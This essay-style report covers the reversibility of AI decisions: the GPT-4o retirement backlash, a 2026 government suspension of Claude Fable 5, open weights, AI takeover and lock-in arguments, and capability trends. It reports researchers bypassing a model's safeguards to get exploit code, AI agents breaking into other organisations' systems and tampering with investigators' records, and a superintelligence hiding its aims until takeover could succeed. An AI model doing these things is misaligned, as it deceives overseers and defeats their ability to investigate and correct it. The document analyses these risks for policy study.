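OpenAI met far more resistance when it withdrew a model that people had used for over a year. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 to replace every other model in ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that this was so users would not have to choose between models. GPT-4o disappeared from most people's accounts. The next day, after many users protested, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. Willison (2025) reproduces both announcements. In the second, OpenAI promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. Platformer's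 *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman admitting that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake".

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One creative business owner called the sudden loss a huge blow. Users who complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice also tended to speak of their rights, which Lai thinks helped turn private grievances into a campaign. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how the protesters argued but not how many users agreed with them.

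OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice, about six months after it first tried to do so. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision partly by reporting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying users could choose the model after August. Even 0.1 per cent of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be half a million people. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

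After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that four days later, OpenAI removed the version that ChatGPT users had known. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. Only OpenAI can reverse the retirement if it was a mistake.

Protests like this may reveal a mistake or get in the way of correcting one. Wu, who studied 61,846 posts from the eight months to March 2026, argues that a newer model does not necessarily replace an older one for people who have built habits around the older one, and that companies should take this into account when they plan a retirement. This is reasonable, and it costs a company little to give notice and keep both models available for a time. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's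 warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Their attachment would then make the model harder to withdraw, whether or not it was good for them.

OpenAI also found a remedy that did not require removing the model. From September 2025, it could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, whichever one the user had chosen. The campaign to keep GPT-4o objected to that too. The protest suggests that a company should expect opposition from users even when it withdraws a model because of a serious danger, and that the opposition will be stronger the longer they have had the model. It did not test whether OpenAI would hold firm in that situation, since in August the company was withdrawing GPT-4o mainly to simplify its product.

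### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced the withdrawal of a hosted model against its provider's wishes. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter imposing an export control, which required the company to get permission before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model, even inside the United States.

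The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and took effect immediately. The government had ordered a partial suspension, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the source of the report behind it. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

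Anthropic objected that this was routine work for people who defend computer systems. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers, and the order was a bigger mistake than the release. Outsiders have reason to treat these results with caution, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

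The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Users got Fable back the next day. In return, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, provide staff to help test them and warn it promptly about serious weaknesses.

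Anthropic was unusually well placed to get the order reversed. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that its executives negotiated directly with the commerce secretary and that investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion. A small developer might have waited much longer. They also report doubts about whether the government can lawfully use export controls to regulate access to a model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The suspension supports its argument, because neither the company nor the public knew beforehand what finding would lead to one or what would end it.

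Kimi K2.7, one of the less capable models that found the same flaws, is from a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American government could remove Fable 5 in an evening but had no comparable way to remove Kimi.

### Weights that anyone can copy

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. The developer can stop offering the download or publish a safer version, but people who have already downloaded the original can keep running it on their own computers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the developer can't monitor what they do with it. A provider like OpenAI may notice a problem over a weekend by monitoring its users, but the publisher of an open-weight model has to rely on other people to report one.

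Open-weight models also limit how long any company can keep a capability to itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months, so the gap does not seem to be closing. The gap is wider for hacking skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

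Suppose a company discovers in January that its new model can break into banks' computers, and decides not to release it. If the lag in hacking skills holds, anyone will be able to download a model about as capable by July or August. The decision gives the banks about six months to repair their software, which could be very valuable, but only if someone tells them what to look for. Otherwise, withholding the model just delays the danger. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it initially restricted Mythos to selected partners.

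The lag is an average over past models and could change. Developers may tune their models to public tests, which would make the true lag longer than the measured one. Withholding a model might also lengthen the lag if followers depend on learning from it, as Lifland and colleagues argue Chinese companies do. Developers of open-weight models may choose to withhold a dangerous capability too. But no single company can rely on that, so a government that wants to keep a capability out of circulation for years would have to bind both open and closed developers, at home and abroad.

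Publishing weights also has large benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside scrutiny first, then research, wider adoption and a broader distribution of power. Of these, scrutiny matters most for correcting mistakes, because anyone can take an open-weight model apart and publish what they find without asking its developer. Publication therefore makes errors easier to discover, even though nobody can recall the model. It also protects users from the owner's mistakes. If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-4o, the people who missed it could have kept using it.

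The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that the benefits of publishing a model may outweigh the added risk when the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will accept. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers according to how safe their developers have shown them to be. Both approaches require a judgement before publication. If a company wrongly keeps a model closed, people lose its benefits for a time, but the company can publish it later. It cannot take back a model that it wrongly published. When a model is near the limit of what is safe, this is a good reason to test it before publishing, but it is a weak reason to withhold a model that is no more capable than those already in circulation.

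### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop frontier AI development if they came to believe that continuing it was too dangerous. He does not assume that they should stop it now. He assumes that they would stop it much as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes, by limiting the computing power used for training and restricting research that would make the limit easier to evade. All but small groups of AI chips would be kept in monitored data centres, and governments would check one another's compliance.

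Barnett then lists 15 developments that would make this much harder or impossible, and rates how far each could be reversed.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI systems that can survive and spread without people |
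| Difficult (6) | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes such as war between the United States and China |
| Reversible (4) | Ways of defeating the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; governments' refusal to accept inspection; lack of credible penalties |

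More efficient training methods belong in the first group because people cannot unlearn them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^25 operations today. Scher and colleagues' draft would let people train models without permission using fewer than 10^22 operations, a thousandth as many. Training the dangerous model would fall below that limit in a little over six years at the slower rate, or about 20 months at the faster one. A government could lower the limit or restrict further research, but it could not withdraw methods that researchers had already published.

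Keeping track of existing chips is in the middle group. Most of the world's AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes it easy to find. But smaller owners are buying more chips, and smuggled ones leave few records. Governments could search for missing chips and buy or seize them, but this would be slow and expensive. Barnett is more pessimistic in his text than in his table, writing that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible".

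Governments can reverse a refusal to accept inspections because it is a political choice. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI, but they or their successors could change their minds if they came to fear an AI race.

Rating each development separately makes the reversible ones look less serious than they may be. Barnett also charts how the 15 developments affect one another. One of them is the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, and the chart shows that eight of the other 14 could lead directly to it. Two of those eight, refusing inspection and defeating the monitoring, are in the reversible group. A government can end its refusal at any time, but by then someone may already have trained such a model.

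### Why training is easier to restrict than use

Barnett emphasises training because training a model takes far more equipment than running it. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but can then run it on a few. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips by its size and its electricity supply. To control the use of a dangerous model, they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

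A company that deletes a model cannot prove to a rival government that it has destroyed every copy, because nobody has yet found a way to verify this. Developers make many copies of a model while training it, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a company shelves a finished model instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, others could steal the weights, and the company could still decide to release the model later.

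Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, help to build a model that could, or be modified into one. The distinction between training and use is especially weak for a model that can do AI research, because its owner could make rapid progress just by running it, even under a limit on training. Governments would therefore need to stop development before anyone trains the first model of that kind. Barnett admits that nobody knows how to recognise that point in advance, because researchers can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

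### Preparing without stopping

Since there may be no clear signal, Barnett recommends acting early, with measures that would not halt AI development:

- Governments should find out where AI chips are, act against smuggling and require new chips to report their location. They should encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- They should keep chip production concentrated in a few places, by controlling exports of the machines that make chips.
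- They should pay for research into monitoring that can tell training from use without exposing everything a data centre does.
- AI companies should have to report their models' capabilities, any serious incidents and the hardware they own, and the law should protect employees who raise concerns.
- The United States and China should begin exchanging information, for example about the location of large data centres.

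Barnett describes the cost of these measures as relatively small. That is fair for research and for reporting duties, which California and the European Union have already begun to impose. Quasi-option value is meant to justify measures like these, which keep an option open at little expense. Steering small customers away from owning chips would have greater drawbacks. It would make universities and new companies depend on a few large firms, some of which compete with them in AI, and would make it harder to run open-weight models privately. It could also strengthen the political influence of AI companies, which Barnett lists as a danger.

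No comparable remedy is offered for users' dependence. Barnett expects people to resist restraint more as AI enters their work and private lives, and hopes to reduce this resistance by keeping existing models in service. The GPT-4o protest offers some support for this, since the protesters wanted to keep an old model and had little interest in a more capable one. Keeping existing models might do less to win over investors who had paid for data centres expecting better ones.

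### The dangers of building an off switch

The ratings are one author's judgement, and another researcher might sort the 15 differently. Barnett also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, so he has reason to stress how quickly the chance of one is disappearing. Readers who share neither his fears nor his aims can still check many of the underlying facts, such as that published weights stay public. It is harder to judge how valuable restraint would be if governments could still impose it, and on that question his paper will persuade mainly those who already think a catastrophe fairly likely.

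A more serious difficulty is that governments could misuse the power to stop AI development, or never give it up. A system for locating every large group of chips and approving every large training run would let a government favour loyal companies and shut down others. Restricting research could require officials to track individual scientists and question them about their work. Barnett and Scher, who favour building an off switch and then halting development, acknowledge part of this risk. In their comparison of four possible futures, they rated the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low for their preferred option, but gave it a middling risk of "bad lock-in", which includes a lasting authoritarian regime. They rated the risk of lock-in the same under the present light-touch approach and higher under an American national project to build advanced AI first.

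The Fable 5 suspension is a small example of why this matters. When the Commerce Department ordered it in a private letter, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for designating the company a supply-chain risk. Ghaffary and Eastland report nothing that ties the order to that dispute, but because the letter was private, outsiders had little chance to find out. A law could require the government to publish its evidence within days, let a court review it, and make every suspension expire unless officials justified it again. The order against Anthropic had none of these protections, and a permanent system of restraint would need them far more.

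The equipment might be harder to retire than the law. Barnett wants the location trackers in new chips to be always on and resistant to tampering, because a tracker that someone can disable cannot prove where a chip is. These features would also keep the trackers working after a legislature decided they were unnecessary or that the government was abusing them. However, if the requirement to install trackers expired by default and the legislature did not renew it, the system would gradually disappear as owners replaced their chips.

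## The argument that some mistakes allow no second attempt

After most mistaken decisions, people can still argue about them. Germany, for example, could close its reactors, regret it and vote again. But Barnett's list of developments that are almost impossible to reverse includes training a catastrophically dangerous AI model. Some philosophers and AI researchers think such a mistake could make any correction impossible, because everyone who might have corrected it would be dead or powerless.

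Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

1. Companies may build AI systems powerful enough to kill everyone or permanently overpower them.
2. Nobody can fully test beforehand how such a system would use that power, because weaker systems do not have it.
3. If the system used its power badly, nobody would be left in a position to correct the mistake.
4. Researchers do not understand AI well enough to get an untested design right.

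If all four are true, people cannot learn to build these systems safely by building them and seeing what goes wrong.

### Why trial and error needs survivors

The general argument is older than today's AI companies. In 2002, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People usually deal with danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argued that this cannot work when the first failure is final, so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He added that they cannot count on institutions that grew out of other kinds of disaster. Air accident investigators, for example, learn from crashes that have already happened.

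Bostrom's definition of existential risk is narrow enough to exclude even a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years, because humanity could recover from it. His first man-made example is the atomic test of 1945, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but scientists had to establish this by calculation. The evidence is more reassuring for a similar worry about particle accelerators, because cosmic rays have already collided many times at far higher energies. There is no such record for superintelligent AI.

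In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) adds that humanity must never suffer such a catastrophe. This standard is demanding because even if the risk were only one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years would be about 37 per cent.

Ord's example of a narrow escape is the Soviet submarine B-59. In October 1962, American ships near Cuba dropped warning charges around it. Its captain, who had lost radio contact, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, and on the three other submarines in the group, the two officers' agreement would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. A nuclear war might not have ended humanity, so the case does not fit the definition perfectly. But it shows how little a society may learn from a near miss, since the public did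 not hear about this one for decades.

People do not always learn even from disasters they survive. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord said that trial and error only really works while people still feel the pain of a disaster.

### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the argument to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the central difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could do both. They write that "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap" (quoted in Adler's review of the book), but those ideas have to work on the first try after it.

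Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem can be solved. They think researchers could solve it by failing and trying again, as the pioneers of flight did, if a failure killed only the people who took the risk.

A supplement to the book, reproduced in the online discussion *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. A town could make a man called Bob its mock dictator to see whether he abused the role. But the townspeople could still beat him up or take the job away, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with a real army.

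Developers could test an AI system by trying to trick it into believing it had a real chance to seize power. To trust the result, they would need a theory of how the system thinks that also held for its more capable successors. The decisive test of that theory would be to give a system the power. Another option Adler considers is to detect a failure early and switch the system off before it escapes. He points out that the detector would have to work the first time, but he is not sure this objection rules out every such scheme.

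Engineers sometimes succeed without a full test if they understand their machines well. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers, by contrast, usually retrain a model that behaves badly until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what went wrong inside it.

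Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are like OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* describes how the company installed sensors to monitor its submersible's carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and eleven months later the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning is useless to people who lack the theory to interpret it. But OceanGate had also dismissed a director who warned that monitoring was not enough, so the case is evidence of bad management as much as of immature engineering.

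Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make an AI system pursue the intended goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Adler, who is not certain of the argument, replies that even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of everyone dying would be far too high if people could do anything about it. His reply is a good reason to take the argument seriously, but it does not settle which remedy to choose, because a remedy can carry catastrophic risks of its own.

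### How a bad order could last

A mistake could also become permanent even if humanity survived. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill asks which events within a lifetime could shape civilisation for as long as it lasts. He draws on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could preserve and enforce almost any set of values.

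Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AI system to enforce the constitution, puts the system in charge of robot soldiers and police, and stores copies in many places. If newer versions start to drift from the original purpose, officials reload the original version and ask it to judge the newer ones. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. A majority vote among the copies could cancel out random changes in any one.

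The government could do this only if someone had already solved the problem of controlling what an AI system values, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider unsolved. Otherwise, a ruler could not rely on the system to preserve his own values. Research on this problem may therefore reduce one danger while making the other more feasible.

MacAskill describes several other mechanisms, each of which would weaken something that now helps societies change course.

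| Mechanism | What allows correction today | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced institutions | Officials reinterpret laws, and soldiers can refuse orders | AI systems enforce the original aims |
| Very long lives | Rulers die, and successors may think differently | The same people, or digital copies of them, stay in power |
| Designed minds | Each generation can question the last | Those in power choose what new AI systems, and perhaps children, value |
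| Self-modification | People change their minds | People make themselves permanently certain of a belief |
| Extreme technological progress | Inventions and bad planning upset regimes | Little is left to invent, and AI forecasts prevent most errors |
| Global concentration of power | Rivals compete and offer alternatives | No outside rival can force a change |
| Lasting advantage for defenders | Conquest removes some regimes | Whoever first holds territory, perhaps in space, can keep it |

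Concentration of power may matter most, because it makes several of the others easier to impose. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and experts. Soviet physicists could shelter geneticists from Lysenko because the government needed physicists. A ruler whose AI systems did the physics and the policing would have much less reason to tolerate physicists who did this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, therefore lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

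Lock-in might begin with only a temporary hold on power. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their rule for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, with invented figures, that each stage has a 10 per cent chance of failing. The regime would then have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which total more than 10,000 years. If it instead faced a 10 per cent chance of falling every decade, its chance of lasting even 200 years would be about 12 per cent. The argument therefore depends on rulers becoming steadily more secure, which few past regimes have managed for long.

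MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, so a fall means that events have settled part of the outcome. If there were only two possible futures, one good and one bad, and they were equally likely today, a fall of that size would be like learning enough by 2100 to put the odds at about 79 to 21 one way or the other. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or AI taking control. The estimate is his own judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen. Good institutions could also last, so the estimate does not mean he sees a one-in-three chance of permanent dictatorship.

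### Whether anyone can freeze values

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values would stop changing. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age biologically, but it still deteriorates and needs revision. A world of immortal beings could also remain divided and competitive. Hanson thinks values would stay fixed only if one power with stable values took over the world, and he is sceptical that a single AI system could suddenly outgrow everyone else. Even then, he expects that power to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

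MacAskill's later essay answers part of this. Firms change partly because new people join them, but a government could avoid this by staffing its offices with copies of an AI system and checking them against the original. A government that refuses to change might still fall behind one that adapts, so it would need to have no rivals or be safe from attack. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI improves itself. The argument depends more on this prediction than on whether software can preserve a set of values.

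Hanson also objects to the remedy MacAskill proposed in his book, which was to limit competition between countries and values so that humanity could reflect before doing anything irreversible. Hanson argues that an authority strong enough to do this could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. The same worry applies to any global system for halting AI. MacAskill had acknowledged some of this tension in the book, writing that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

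### Resilience against anticipation

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case against trying to prevent every danger in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers and recover). He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever materialise. Money spent preventing the imaginary ones cannot go to hospitals, research or emergency services, which help in any disaster. A ban can also make people less safe, because the same technology often brings both risks and protection.

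Suppose, with invented figures, that experts warn of 100 dangers, each of which would cost £1 million to prevent. Only three are real, but nobody knows which, and the damage from each would cost £20 million to repair. Preventing everything costs £100 million, while waiting and repairing costs £60 million. But if one of the three would kill everyone, no repair is possible and the £60 million figure no longer applies. Wildavsky did accept prevention where people could predict a danger well.

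Wildavsky's argument is still useful against careless claims that a mistake would be final. People can imagine a final catastrophe for almost any technology, including recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and a society that halted them all for that reason would be poorer and less able to cope with real disasters. Advocates of prevention therefore need to explain how the catastrophe would happen and why nobody could stop it partway. According to an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than everyone. Survivors might learn from it, though only after terrible losses and only if they still controlled their own affairs.

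Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar view to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI methods advance faster than useful products are built, and that organisations adopt those products more slowly still. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to reorganise buildings and jobs around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, since a hospital or power company demands evidence first. An AI system would have to work reliably in minor roles before anyone gave it an important one, so people would discover many of its faults early. They favour resilience over restricting who may have AI, partly because restriction concentrates the technology in a few organisations, where one failure could do great damage.

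That is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence automatically brings power, but it is much weaker if an AI system can take access that nobody gave it. Slow adoption could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began in an internal test that involved no customers.

### Two meanings of "first try"

Another reply, common in online debates among AI researchers, is that "first try" can mean two things. If it means the first general AI system anyone builds, the claim looks false, because today's systems are already fairly general and nowhere near strong enough to overpower humanity. Developers will probably make many attempts before any system is that strong. "First try" may also mean that nobody can undo the widespread adoption of AI. That may be true, but it gives no special reason to fear AI, because nobody could easily undo electricity or the internet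 either.

Both points are sound, but Yudkowsky and Soares mean the first time an AI system could win if it tried. Critics can fairly call this the last try in a long series, but that leaves open whether the earlier attempts will have taught people enough.

An alignment researcher in the online discussion *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thinks humanity will have many chances to catch the problem. The researcher extends the story of Bob to a series of Bobs who work as interns, then as managers, and later perhaps govern a town and a province. The researcher argues that it would be strange for every Bob with bad intentions to hide them perfectly while still failing at other tasks. If the story ended badly, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". Another participant answers that developers may fix every failure they see and still miss one that appears only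 when an AI system can actually take over.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose an advanced system would have a 40 per cent chance of causing a final catastrophe if people had learned nothing from earlier failures. A share *t* of that danger comes from faults that also appear in weaker systems, and each smaller failure lets developers halve it. After *n* failures:

remaining risk = 40% × [(1 − t) + t × 0.5ⁿ]

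If *t* is 90 per cent, four failures reduce the risk to about 6 per cent. If *t* is 50 per cent, the risk is still about 21 per cent after four failures and 20 per cent after ten. More practice therefore helps little against faults that weak systems never show. Nobody knows the value of *t*, and it may change as the systems change.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

Smaller failures have come first, as the gradualists expected. In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and people found out. Both companies halted some of their work and agreed to admit outside evaluators, although Congress has passed no law in response. Yudkowsky and Soares had complained in August 2025 that humanity met earlier warning signs with "a collective shrug". As a prediction, that now looks too pessimistic.

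However, the incidents are weak evidence of how a system capable of taking over would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares expect weak systems to fail clumsily but expect no such failures from a superintelligence, because it would not act until it could succeed. If so, a system with no visible failures could be either safe or good at concealment. People may also misread the failures they do see. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* warns that a signal which might once have united a country can now get lost in noise.

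The evidence is mixed on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Anthropic identified one cause of misbehaviour by experimenting with training tasks that reward cheating. This is some progress towards the kind of diagnosis NASA made after the Apollo fire, and developers can apply the finding to later models. But Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's simulation did not carry over even to its successor. OpenAI caught the problem before release, which is how gradual learning is supposed to work.

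None of the incidents removed the people who could correct the mistake. But OpenAI's agents tampered with some of the records that investigators later needed, so an AI system can damage a society's ability to understand a failure without physically harming anyone. This is far from showing that an AI system could disable every person and institution that opposed it. That claim still rests mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist.

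### Fifteen doublings between reviews

How fast AI improves is a separate question from whether people can repair a mistake. A society that approached a final mistake slowly would still have only one chance to avoid it. Rapid progress causes trouble even when people can repair every mistake, because the technology may have changed completely before the next review. Slower progress does give people more time to learn from smaller failures. One commenter on the online post *The Problem* guessed that three years of near-human AI before superintelligence would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

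METR measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reported that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from 2026, gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

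| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | About 9 | About 640 times |
| 4 months | 15 | About 33,000 times |
| 89 days | About 20 | About 1.5 million times |

At the four-month doubling rate, models would go in five years from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 16 years of full-time work. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its present tasks, and the best models reached that limit in the spring of 2026, so METR can no longer easily check whether the trend is continuing. Most of the tasks involve software, and the measure is based on a 50% success rate, which may be too low to be of much use to a hospital. Being able to do tasks that are twice as long also does not make a model twice as dangerous.

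Even the slowest rate in the table is fast compared with how quickly most institutions act. The European Commission will evaluate the AI Act every four years after its first evaluation in 2029. An adjustment to the ozone treaty, one of the quickest procedures in international law, takes about a year from proposal to effect, which is long enough for three doublings at the four-month rate. Governments and companies can act much faster when they only have to stop something, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. When AI outpaces the procedures for weighing evidence, officials are left with blunter measures such as suspension.

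Lawmakers could have some reviews start when AI systems pass a set level of capability, instead of on a fixed date. The reviews would then come sooner if the technology sped up and later if it slowed down. This would require tests that still work on the best models, and METR's current tasks barely do.

### Using AI to correct mistakes faster

AI might speed up correction too. The strongest evidence comes from software, where a program can often check whether a fault is real and whether a repair works. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and fix security flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, and the average cost was about $152 per task. OpenAI's agents did similar work during the company's September 2026 halt.

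In the thalidomide disaster, most of the time went on noticing the pattern of birth defects, and software that read medical records from many clinics might have connected them with the drug much sooner. AI would help less with other kinds of mistake. The subpostmasters in the Horizon scandal needed access to the error logs and an authority willing to listen, and faster analysis would have given them neither. AI could have helped Patterson measure lead, but it would not have removed the companies' reasons to keep selling leaded petrol.

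People also have to be able to trust the AI that does the checking. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on agents running on one of the models that had taken part in it. Using a different developer's model would lower the chance that the checker shared the faults of the system it checked. Investigators could also plant known problems in the records and count how many the AI missed, to learn how far they could rely on it before they had to act on its findings.
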